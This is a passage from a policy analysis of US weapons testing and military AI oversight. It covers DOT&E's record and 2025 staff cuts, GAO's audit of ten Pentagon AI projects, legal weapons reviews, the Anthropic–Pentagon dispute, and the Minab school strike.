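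Congress created the office, also known as DOT&E after its director's title, in 1983. The Senate voted for it 91 to 5, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), names two of the failures behind the law: the M16 rifle, which jammed in combat in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York air-defense gun.

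The Sergeant York was supposed to protect tanks from planes and helicopters. It had two 40-millimeter guns, a radar adapted from a fighter's, and a computer to aim them. The Army ordered it into production in 1982 despite poor early trials. In 1985, Army crews used it in mock battles and fired it at drones, and the new testing office evaluated the results. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled the program that August, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion. By then, Soviet helicopters could fire missiles from beyond the Sergeant York's range, so it would have left the tanks exposed even if it had met every specification.

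A developmental test can miss that kind of problem because it compares prototypes with technical specifications, and the manufacturer may run it. An operational test has ordinary troops use production models, and the law bars the manufacturer from taking part. The armed services run these tests, and the operational test office sends its own evaluation to the secretary of defense and Congress. Until Congress has that report, a major program can usually build only a small share of the planned total, often about 10 percent.

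In an operational test of the hypothetical loitering munition, a platoon that had been awake all night might operate it, and another unit might hide the launchers among water tankers.

### The record

The office judges whether a system is effective, suitable and survivable. An effective system can complete its missions. A suitable one is practical to operate and maintain, which is not quite the same as being reliable. DOT&E (2011) explains that a reliable system may be unsuitable because it is unsafe or hard to use, while an unreliable one may be suitable if crews can repair it easily. Survivability includes resistance to cyberattack. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives these results:

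| Finding | Fiscal years 2016–2024 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 89 of 167 (53%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Suitable | 77 of 159 (48%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| Survivable | 40 of 132 (30%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

The results for 2025 cover so few systems that the differences from earlier years could be chance, so the nine-year figures are more informative. Over those nine years, nearly half the systems were not fully effective, although engineers had spent years testing them and officials had signed off on several stages of their development. These systems would not necessarily have caused a serious failure. The office rates a system as only partly effective if, for example, it works poorly in some of the conditions that troops are likely to meet.

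Suitability seems to have been better in the past. DOT&E's *State of Reliability* (2010) reported that only about 75 percent of systems had been suitable over the previous 25 years, and *Cost of Unsuitability* found more than a quarter of major systems unsuitable between 1984 and 2006. It is unclear how much of the later drop to 48 percent is real, because the recent figures don't count systems that DOT&E rates "partially" suitable as suitable, and the mix of weapons has changed.

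These figures also don't give the detection rate of operational testing. To calculate it, someone would have to follow the systems that passed and count how many later failed in service for reasons a test could have revealed.

### New faults and old ones

The most useful evidence on what these tests add is a survey from fiscal year 2014. Congress suspected that programs were discovering problems in operational tests that they should have found or fixed earlier. For DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E*, the office therefore went through 48 programs that had just been tested and sorted every problem serious enough to hurt its verdict. Fifteen programs had none. The other 33 had 69 between them:

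- 11 problems (16 percent) were new, and earlier tests could not have found them;
- 16 (23 percent) were new, but earlier tests could have found them;
- 42 (61 percent) were already known.

Only about one problem in six needed an operational test to reveal it. The true share may be lower, because the office made these judgments itself and had some interest in showing that its tests were necessary. Someone had already recorded most of the problems before the test began, and a reviewer with access to those records could have asked about them.

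Most of the programs that entered their main or follow-on operational tests with known suitability problems had at least put fixes in place. But five of the nine programs with known effectiveness problems had no fix for one or more of them. The following year, DOT&E complained again that many programs "unfortunately choose" to enter operational testing with important problems unresolved.

Testing a known problem again can be useful. An official can't tell from a defect list whether a defect matters, and a program manager can argue that troops will work around it. That argument is harder to make after a crew has tried to work around the defect and failed its mission.

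Problems that only an operational test can reveal often involve the people using the system. In 2022, the Army had soldiers try its IVAS goggles, which show maps and night vision in front of the eyes. The Pentagon's operational test office reported that most of the soldiers had physical symptoms such as headaches, eyestrain or nausea. On one firing range, they also hit fewer targets and took longer than with their existing equipment. Checking that the display met its brightness specification would not have revealed any of these problems.

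### What program officials believed

Cybersecurity is one of the few areas where we can compare officials' confidence in their weapons with what happened when testers attacked them. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed tests the Pentagon carried out between 2012 and 2017. The report covers ordinary software and networks and doesn't name the weapons.

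Testers examined weapons under development and, mostly using simple tools, found vulnerabilities in nearly all of them that could defeat the mission. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

Officials from the programs GAO visited nonetheless believed their systems were secure, and they dismissed some of the test results as unrealistic. Officials at one defense agency had no test results to support their belief and pointed instead to a list of the security controls they had installed. Such a list can be accurate even when users can bypass the controls. One weapon gave administrators more access than ordinary users, so a reviewer would have been right to mark access control as installed. But the weapon sent its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's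 password and log in with it.

The tests also exposed problems with operators. One system's alarm detected the attackers, but the crew ignored it because it was always red. Testers crashed another system, and its operators suspected nothing because it often crashed.

One program had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities identified in an earlier assessment. Officials said they had found a solution, but blamed the contractor for not putting it in place. Someone reading the program's plans might have assumed the problem was solved.

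The officials may have been partly right that the tests were unrealistic, since test teams sometimes start with access that an enemy would have to gain. But GAO noted that the tests were short and left out some kinds of attack, and that many programs had never had one, so the known vulnerabilities were probably only a fraction of the total.

### Drone boats off California

Tests of autonomous vessels have exposed problems that are hard to find by examining one product at a time. In July 2025, the Navy held a trial off California to show off the Pentagon's leading drone boats. According to Jeans, writing for Reuters that August, one boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another drone boat hit it, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. In a separate test weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under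 tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing the captain into the water.

The collision is well established because Reuters obtained videos. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a gray boat adrift and a black one approaching at high speed. The causes are less certain. Reuters relied on a dozen people familiar with the program for its account, which TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) summarizes as a mixture of software faults, failed communications and human error. It is unclear whether machine learning played any part. L3Harris, which supplied some of the software for controlling the boats, said it stood behind the product's safety.

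These trials were closer to demonstrations than to independent operational tests, but they put several companies' boats and software in the same water. Each company could have submitted accurate documentation for its own boat without considering what would happen when a rival's boat stalled in front of it.

The Navy was already buying boats in quantity, so any design fault exposed in a trial would have to be fixed on many more of them. It had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month, according to the Reuters story carried by StratNews Global. Supporters of faster fielding can still reasonably say that trials are the right place for collisions, particularly between uncrewed boats.

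### A smaller test office

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. The memo, Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), called some of the office's work redundant or not required by law. It said such work made it harder to get the best systems to troops quickly, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists the authorized civilian positions before and after:

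| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Press accounts give a higher starting figure than the table. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports 126 authorized civilian positions, 106 of them filled. That figure also comes from GAO, so the table probably omits some units. Military Times (2026) reports that the reorganization abolished two directorates, one for networks, space and missile defense and the other for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Neither has a row in the table, which may explain the missing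 37 positions, though this is unconfirmed. Another common figure, 94, counts the people on staff in May 2025. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that 82 of them were civilians.

By January 2026, the office had lost either 49 or 64 percent of its civilian positions, depending on the starting figure. It then had 45 civilian positions, a different count from the 45 people in Hegseth's order, who included 15 from the military. The land warfare staff, who would probably oversee a weapon like the loitering munition, shrank from 19 to 5.

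The number of programs that the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programs had finished testing, the Pentagon had canceled or merged others, and in some cases the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary. The drop of 92 therefore overstates the loss of scrutiny, but some of the removals are hard to explain. POGO points out that the office stopped overseeing operational tests of the Army's new XM7 rifle, even though its own latest report had given the rifle a low chance of getting through a 72-hour mission without a critical failure. (POGO's totals, 251 programs before and 152 after, are lower because they count only operational testing. The office oversees some programs only for live-fire tests, which examine how well weapons destroy targets and withstand attack.)

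Each employee has more to do, even though the list of programs is shorter. The number of programs per civilian position rose from between 2.1 and 3.0 before the cuts to 3.8 afterward. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to a contractor's store of test data for about two months.

Military AI may be most affected by a gap in oversight that existed before the cuts. The Pentagon can field new systems through the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route that skips some of the usual steps. In fiscal year 2024, Congress gave the office $10.6 million to oversee more of the efforts using this route, but by February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110. Staff feared that the services could use the route to avoid operational tests. There are also good reasons to choose it for an AI system that changes quickly.

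GAO concluded that the cuts had raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. It identified no confirmed case of this, or of anyone being harmed. Much of its evidence came from the office's remaining staff, who know the work best but have an interest in a bigger office. Still, a year without a confirmed case is not very reassuring, because undocumented shortfalls come to light only when something goes wrong.

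The strongest reason to expect little harm from the staff cuts is that the armed services still run the tests. A former senior official made this argument in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), adding that lower testing standards would be more worrying than a smaller office. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a research institute, objects in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* that service testers answer to leaders who want their weapons fielded. Both could be right, since the tests may continue much as before while fewer outsiders can contradict an optimistic reading of the results.

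### The budget and the missing reports

Congress did not accept the planned savings at first. The Department of War's budget document *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) shows $349 million for operational test and evaluation in fiscal year 2025 and $336 million in 2026. The request for 2027 is $112 million, a cut of two-thirds. That is about 3 cents of every $100 in the Pentagon's request for research, development and testing, down from 16 cents in 2026.

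In November 2025, Hegseth gave a broader reason for changes of this kind: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The idea is that troops are in more danger without a new weapon than with an imperfect one. Whether that is true depends on the weapon's faults, which the test office exists partly to find.

On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its public website. A defense official said adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details into profiles of American weaknesses (Defense News, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). The concern is plausible, since current AI models are good at piecing together scattered facts, but removing links does little to protect reports that anyone could have copied for years. POGO (2026) found the files still on the Pentagon's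 site on August 17 and published its own archive. It also argues that the removal breaks laws requiring an unclassified annual report and public access to it.

Withholding future reports would matter more. An enemy would learn less, but so would outside researchers, who have few other ways to check whether approved weapons work. The nine-year record above comes from a report that the office published four months before it took down the links.

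### What operational tests miss

Operational tests usually involve few trials, which limits the reliability they can demonstrate. They can also be unrealistic. The office assessed 26 tests in fiscal year 2025 and rated 16 fully adequate, six partly adequate and four inadequate. It lacked the data for at least one of its main findings in 10 of its 28 evaluations.

The office is independent and often criticizes weapons, but that year it approved 28 of the 29 overall test strategies and 87 of the 88 individual test plans it received, though often with conditions. These plans don't match the 26 completed tests one for one, and some tests fell short because of how the services carried them out.

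Testers have particular difficulty imitating the enemy. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* says the Navy has no moving target that accurately represents a diesel-electric submarine, and that recent tests of ships' electronic warfare systems had only two validated models of enemy threats. Ranges are too small for some long-range weapons. The same document says testers need more expertise in software and data analysis to measure the risks of AI-enabled systems. An opposing force that follows a script is a poor substitute for an enemy looking for a model's weaknesses, so a test of the loitering munition should let the opposing soldiers invent their own decoys.

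Testing often comes too late for a redesign, a complaint Hawley made about Patriot. Involving testers earlier would help, but according to Warren's letter, GAO found in December 2025 that Pentagon policy for the main acquisition routes largely leaves this out.

A bad test result also doesn't keep a weapon out of production by itself. The secretary of defense can order full production anyway, and Congress can pay for it, as happened with the F-35 fighter despite reports of serious deficiencies. That can be the right decision. In October 2001, the office reported that the Predator drone was neither effective nor suitable, partly because it coped poorly with bad weather, but the Predator was then flying over Afghanistan, where commanders found it extremely useful.

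The Predator's commanders still had reason to want the test results, which showed when not to rely on the aircraft. One of the office's directors wrote in a DOT&E annual report that without adequate testing, "we would not have understood the specific conditions" in which systems work. If tests showed that the loitering munition could distinguish launchers from trucks in open desert but not under nets, the Army could field it for the desert and forbid its use elsewhere until engineers had fixed the problem.

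## How well have reviews of military AI been carried out so far?

For decades the Pentagon's operational testers published how well weapons did in their tests, but nothing comparable exists for reviews of military AI. The public record is mainly a few statements by officials, an audit covering ten AI projects and some studies of the rules. These sources show a fair amount about whether offices did the work the rules assign them, but hardly anything about how many faults that work caught.

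### How many weapons have had the senior review?

The most recent official figure is from March 2019, when a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review", more than six years after the requirement was introduced. Human Rights Watch points out that the Congressional Research Service knew of none either.

Breaking Defense noted in 2023 that the statement could mean either that no program had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality to trigger the review, or that the Pentagon had waived the review for those that did. Timing may also explain the zero, because the directive doesn't apply to laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments, and the most advanced autonomous programs were still at that stage in 2023. One was the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a project to build uncrewed jets.

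The exemptions also keep the number of reviews down. In 2023 the Pentagon extended the exemption for automated defenses to networked weapons that people supervise remotely. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the new exemption for weapons defending drones was also very loose, since almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending it. So a count of zero could mean that the Pentagon had been cautious about autonomous weapons, or that it had narrowly defined which ones needed review. In either case, its senior officials had no practice at reviewing them.

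After the 2023 rewrite, officials mostly stopped answering questions about reviews. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* quotes a spokesperson who declined that September to discuss the process for any particular weapon. A month earlier, a senior official working on autonomy had been more open, telling the outlet that "we have started" the process but that the details were "not unclassified". At least one review was probably under way by then, although the official may have meant only the working group's early talks with programs. It is unclear whether any review has since ended in an approval or a refusal.

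The Congressional Research Service has also become vaguer. In January 2025, its *Defense Primer* (2025) still described the United States as not known to have lethal autonomous weapons. Its *Defense Primer* (2026), from March, notes only that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country is developing or has developed them. The new wording may only reflect editorial caution, but the 2019 figure of zero is too old to rely on.

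There is a reasonable case for secrecy about individual weapons, because an enemy who learned that the hypothetical loitering munition had passed its second review would know to start building decoys. Publishing yearly totals of reviews, approvals and refusals seems less likely to help an enemy.

### What Congress gets to see

The congressional defense committees should know more than the public does. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 requires the Pentagon to send them a report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. According to the text on AGORA, each report must list the weapons that senior officials approved and those that received a waiver, with dates. The following year's act added legal reviews to the report and required the Pentagon to notify Congress of each new waiver within 30 days, according to AGORA. The Pentagon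 also has 30 days to notify Congress of any change to the directive.

No waiver seems to have been made public yet, and it is unclear whether the committees have received any of the annual reports. The 30-day deadline for notifying Congress runs from the date of the waiver, so a weapon could be used in combat before Congress learns of the waiver. That delay may be unavoidable if waivers are to be useful in an emergency.

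The committees couldn't tell from a list of approvals and waivers whether the senior review catches faults. Eight approvals could mean that all eight weapons were sound or that officials approve whatever they receive. The committees would learn more from how many weapons the programs submitted, and from what the programs changed or withdrew after reviewers questioned them. They would still have to wait for more reviews, because even if officials approved all of the first eight weapons, their long-run refusal rate could be as high as 31 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

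In a June 2026 letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how an updated directive would prevent friendly fire and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had its own staff for limiting civilian harm (Gallego, 2026). He also warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting civilians or allied troops so that the host country would expel American forces. Ordinary reliability testing could easily miss this danger. Gallego asked for a reply by June 26, and it is unclear whether he got one.

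The Senate's draft of the next defense act would require the Pentagon to report to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its AI safety tests, according to NOTUS. But the Arms Control Association calls the draft's path through the full Congress uncertain.

### Ten AI projects

The best evidence on reviews of machine-learning systems comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-107837), which GAO, Congress's auditor, published on October 14, 2026. It covers "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. That approach applies to far more systems than the senior review does, including software that isn't a weapon. A 2021 memo set out six general tenets, and a 2022 plan turned them into 64 lines of work.

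GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon in the summer of 2025 and asked each about one use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three agencies that deal with intelligence, maps and weapons of mass destruction. The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The answers below come from EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*.

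| Topic | Answers | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | Four said there were none | Whether other requirements covered the same ground under another name |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven said yes, three didn't know | Who would act on a bad result |
| Operational risks | Six had identified some, four had not | Whether those four had looked for any |
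| Oversight bodies in official guidance | Nine had set them up or begun to | How much power the bodies have |
| Oversight activities in official guidance | Seven had taken steps | Whether the activities take place |

The answers about requirements are probably the most worrying, because tests are unlikely to check something that nobody wrote down, such as whether operators can trace how the software reached a result. A more innocent explanation is that an engineer may have written a sensible accuracy requirement without having heard of the tenets.

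The uncertainty about monitoring is harder to explain away. If the person answering Congress's auditors for a project doesn't know whether anyone will monitor its outputs, either no monitoring plan exists or the people running the project haven't received it. Either way, a model could get worse for months before anyone responsible for it noticed.

Between four and all ten of the projects had at least one of these gaps, depending on how much the gaps overlap. The last two rows also show that at least two organizations had an oversight body, or had started to form one, but had taken no steps to assign it any work.

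Two comments from the survey suggest that some of the problems originate outside the projects. A Marine Corps respondent said the Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, where much of the work on weapons presumably takes place. An Air Force respondent complained that contractors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms. Without that information, a reviewer has to rely on the contractor's own account or on trials.

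### What ten cases can show

GAO warned that its findings don't generalize to the rest of the Pentagon, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and probably had more. GAO did not choose its ten projects at random. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be compatible with anything from 12 to 74 percent of all projects, so the actual uncertainty is wider than that range.

It is hard to tell which way the selection of projects biases the results. If the organizations offered projects they were proud of, the others may be in worse shape. If they offered projects that had just started, some of the missing requirements may have been added since. The answers also come from people involved in the projects, who may have misremembered or described them too favorably. Because the answers cover only paperwork and plans, they can't be used to judge whether a system works.

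GAO found several clear exceptions among the ten cases, which is still enough to show that not every Pentagon AI project has requirements matching the tenets and not every project office knows how it will monitor its system.

### The council that stopped meeting

GAO's findings about the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office don't depend on the sample. The office writes the guidance on Responsible AI and leaves the services and agencies to carry it out. Since May 2021, they have been supposed to compare problems in a working council, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk. The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, so most or all of it fell within this gap.

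Officials from four organizations told GAO that, during the months when the council had lapsed, they ran into problems that collaboration would have helped with. Air Force officials, for instance, had trouble obtaining other services' practices while building their own oversight. The council still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet, and GAO thinks it could lapse again.

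The office's Responsible AI Division is also very small. A 2023 memo authorized ten positions, including one for an AI ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. In April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 lines of work were still unfinished.

A defender of the Pentagon could reply that neither three people nor ten could have reviewed 378 projects. They could also argue that the services, which do the reviewing, know their own systems best, and that a central council can easily add another meeting that delays everyone. The officials who let the council lapse were also working on other tools meant to make AI safer. GAO did not connect the lapse to any faulty system.

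Those points are fair, but they don't help the Marine who can't open the tools on a classified network. A service can't easily solve that kind of problem alone, and solving it once is cheaper than solving it ten times. The Pentagon seems to agree. In an email, it accepted GAO's two recommendations, a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing, but GAO still lists both as open.

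The Pentagon's inspector general had already examined the same office in 2024. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s…* (2025) made two recommendations, and the office had completed one by publication and agreed to act on the other. According to a DoD OIG press release, the office was overdue in writing both its AI policy and its plan for carrying out the Pentagon's AI adoption strategy. As a result, people elsewhere in the Pentagon didn't know exactly what the office was responsible for, and the lack of a policy caused confusion between it and the Chief Information Office, and a reviewer who doesn't know who is responsible for a problem is less likely to get it fixed. Neither the inspector general nor GAO measured a detection rate, but both found that the office was late with basic tasks.

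### Do the buying rules tell reviewers what to look for?

Much military AI is software, and the Pentagon buys most custom software through its Software Acquisition Pathway. It wrote the pathway's main instruction in 2020 so that software programs would not have to follow rules meant for ships and tanks. A program first writes its plans, including a test strategy and a cybersecurity strategy, and then releases the software in many small increments.

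Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced two hypothetical programs, one to buy an AI system and one to buy ordinary software, through the planning phase. At each point where a program must write a document or make a decision, they noted whether the acquisition rules gave explicit, partial or no direction on matters important for AI.

The rules covered cybersecurity and modular software development well. They gave weak or no guidance on how to manage training data, trace which model produced a result, decide when to retrain, and respond as performance drifts. Other Pentagon documents fill some of these gaps, but a program office has to find them and work out how they apply. Lugo and Davis conclude that offices rely on their own interpretations, which are inconsistent.

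That interpretation can matter a lot. Suppose a targeting tool mislabels 1 percent of objects when officials approve it, and the rate later rises to 3 percent. Analysts check 100 of its results every month. If the program office investigates whenever they find three or more errors, it will catch the change in 58 percent of the months after the rise, but it will also have a false alarm in about 8 percent of the months before. If it waits for five errors, false alarms almost disappear, but it will catch the change in only 18 percent of months. Either rule could be sensible, depending on what the tool is for. An office with no rule may not notice the change at all, and the main instruction apparently doesn't require one.

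Lugo and Davis studied documents, so actual program offices may do much better than the rules demand, or worse. They also worked from an invented program, and other readers might have graded the same passages differently. But their results fit GAO's survey, in which three project offices didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems. Lugo and Davis recommend a special branch of the pathway for AI and changes to the documents that programs already write. The second looks easier, because it adds questions to documents that reviewers have to read anyway.

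Programs may also be slow to learn from one another. GAO reported that Pentagon officials weren't prepared to share lessons from AI purchases through a government-wide repository, because the department's policies didn't require anyone to collect them. If one office discovers that its contract doesn't give testers access to the training data, another may well sign a contract with the same omission.

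### Legal weapons reviews

Nobody knows exactly how many states check whether their new weapons are lawful, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I doesn't require them to disclose it. More than 170 states are party to the protocol, but perhaps only 20 have made a regular review procedure public. Sweden and the United States have held such reviews since 1974, three years before the protocol was adopted. Other states may review weapons without disclosing it, or may trust the country that sold them the weapon.

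It is just as unclear how often these reviews have stopped or changed a weapon. Governments rarely publish the opinions, and no published rejection seems to involve machine learning. Careful reviewers might still reject few weapons, because very few are unlawful in all circumstances. A lawyer could approve the loitering munition for use in empty desert but forbid it near roads that water tankers use. Military lawyers may also persuade a program's staff to drop an unlawful feature long before writing a formal opinion, so no rejection is recorded.

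Machine learning makes legal review harder, mainly because retraining can change a weapon after its review. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) treats it as well known that battlefield technology changes faster than armed forces do. If a legal review takes 90 days and the contractor updates the model every two weeks, the contractor will have updated it six times before the lawyers finish. The problem is worse if the system keeps learning in the field, because no lawyer will have reviewed the version used in combat. An army can avoid that by freezing the model between updates, but the system then loses some of the adaptability that made it attractive.

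The law also sets no acceptable error rate, so a lawyer who learns that a model mistakes one truck in 100 for a launcher has no figure to compare it with. It would help to know how often tired soldiers make the same mistake with the same pictures. That comparison is fairly inexpensive to run, and programs have no obvious reason to leave it out of the review package.

Lawyers disagree about whether software that only proposes targets needs a legal review under Article 36, which covers new weapons and any new "means or method of warfare". A state that decides no review is needed could buy a system that influences thousands of strikes without any legal review of the system itself, though each strike would still have to be lawful.

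Pressure on reviewers is growing in at least one area, counter-drone weapons. In a memo of November 5, 2026, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use these weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force in charge of them (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through that task force's legal adviser. The corrected memo also omits the earlier version's line about coordinating a fielding review with help from a deputy general counsel. It is unclear why, or whether anyone else will coordinate that review.

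It is reasonable to record the harm caused by delay, because unauthorized drones have been flying over American bases and officials who refuse a weapon rarely have to answer for an attack it might have stopped. But the record will be one-sided unless it also includes the approvals that went wrong. Lawyers also have a reason not to ask for another month of testing if they know that every such request will go into a report on inaction.

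### Britain

Britain's rules are clearer than the American ones about who is responsible for an AI system, but even less is public about how they work in practice. JSP 936 had been in force for two years by November 2026, yet the Ministry of Defence doesn't seem to have published how many systems have gone through it, how many needed high-level approval, or whether a Responsible AI Senior Officer has ever stopped a project. Military lawyers at the ministry's doctrine center in Shrivenham conduct its legal weapons reviews, and the ministry keeps their opinions private too.

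The results of British reviews would be easy to measure. The system's named officers should know which projects were submitted, which were changed and which were stopped, so the ministry could quickly total the numbers. It could publish them without revealing what any weapon can do. Until it does, there is no way to tell whether JSP 936 has made Britain's reviews better than the American ones or has only described them better.

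### A supplier says no

In early 2026 Anthropic, the supplier of the Claude language models, made a judgment usually expected from a reviewer. It held that such models weren't reliable enough for what it called fully autonomous weapons, and objected to the Pentagon using them that way. The two sides also disagreed about domestic surveillance. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to bar defense contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

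The Pentagon holds that a company shouldn't decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. GAO notes that the Pentagon's current strategy calls for models free from usage policies that could limit lawful military uses. With such policies in place, a commander who relied on a model could learn in the middle of a war that its maker objected to the next mission. Unlike companies, elected governments also answer to voters for how they fight.

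Anthropic's warning deserves weight because the maker of a model has seen it fail more often than anyone else has. Suppliers also tend to overstate what their products can do, so a warning that costs the supplier business deserves more weight than a reassurance. But the warning is only a general judgment and doesn't give a reviewer a failure rate for a particular task, which would take trials to measure.

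Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 rewrite of the directive, thinks the fight was needless. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Schneider, he agreed with Anthropic that language models aren't ready for autonomous weapons, but said that as far as he knew the Pentagon hadn't asked for that. He found it hard to imagine such a weapon passing the Pentagon's review. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, he and Lauren Kahn add that the two sides were partly using different definitions, and that putting a language model in a weapon would greatly increase the testing needed to show it works.

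Horowitz knows the review process better than almost anyone outside the government, and he may well be right. But he helped design it, and there is no public record of a weapon failing it. A company that doubts its model is safe for a certain use can't tell whether the Pentagon's reviewers would catch the problem, so it has some reason to insist on its own limit.

The dispute is still in court. Bot Mutiny reports that on October 13, 2026, Anthropic asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge to the supply-chain designation. The Pentagon declined to comment.

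## Does human approval of each strike catch what earlier reviews missed?

People often defend imperfect targeting software by saying that a person checks every target before anyone attacks it. Because Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover software that only proposes targets, that check may be the last chance to catch the software's mistakes.

Human approval of each strike can catch errors that earlier reviews missed, because the officer can see things that no test could have included, such as this morning's fog or a school bus parked beside a missile launcher. The officer can also refuse one bad proposal without taking the whole tool out of service. If software mislabels one building in ten but people catch nearly all of these errors, an army keeps most of the speed and makes few of the mistakes. But the officer needs information that the software lacked, enough time to look at it and the authority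 to reject the strike.

### Five steps and one database

American procedure for a target chosen in advance has roughly five steps, some of which staff may carry out at the same time.

| Step | Question | Where the answer mostly comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Is this a military target, with reasonable certainty? | Intelligence database, images, intercepted messages |
| No-strike list | Is it a school, hospital or other protected site? | A list that analysts compile from much the same intelligence |
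| Collateral damage estimate | How many civilians might the weapon harm? | Recorded uses of nearby buildings, blast radius, time of day |
| Legal advice | Would the attack be lawful? | Results of the first three steps |
| Commander's decision | Is it worth attacking now, with this weapon? | A summary of everything above |

Five people can each do their job properly and still miss that a target is a clinic. Suppose the database lists a building as a barracks, but it became a clinic five years ago. The analyst confirms that the building matches the entry. The person checking the no-strike list finds no clinic there, because nobody has recorded one. The person estimating the damage counts families in the neighboring houses but no patients in the "barracks". The lawyer advises on an attack on a barracks, and the commander approves it.

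The five steps add little protection when they all depend on the same false entry, just as review panels add little when they all read the same documentation package. At any step, a recent photograph, an hour of drone video or an internet search could reveal that the target is a clinic, but only if someone asks for it.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike nine months later, so most of what the public knows about how it was approved comes from anonymous officials.

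| Claim | Basis | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The strike killed well over 100 people, mostly children | Iranian authorities and press investigations | Established, though tolls range from 156 to 182 |
| The United States carried it out | US officials, a UN mission, reported missile fragments | Very likely; Washington had not formally accepted blame by July |
| Old data marked the school as part of the base | Officials describing preliminary findings; satellite images | Likely |
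| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Three anonymous sources who spoke to CNN | Plausible but unconfirmed |
| Over-reliance on AI contributed | Press reports citing officials; other officials doubt it | Disputed |

In March, two officials described the preliminary findings to The Intercept (2026). One called the strike a "targeting error" in which the military mistook the school for part of the base. Another defense agency had supplied the outdated coordinates. In September, a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible and that the strike was a war crime (Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that even an honest mistake can break the law of war, because armed forces must take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians.

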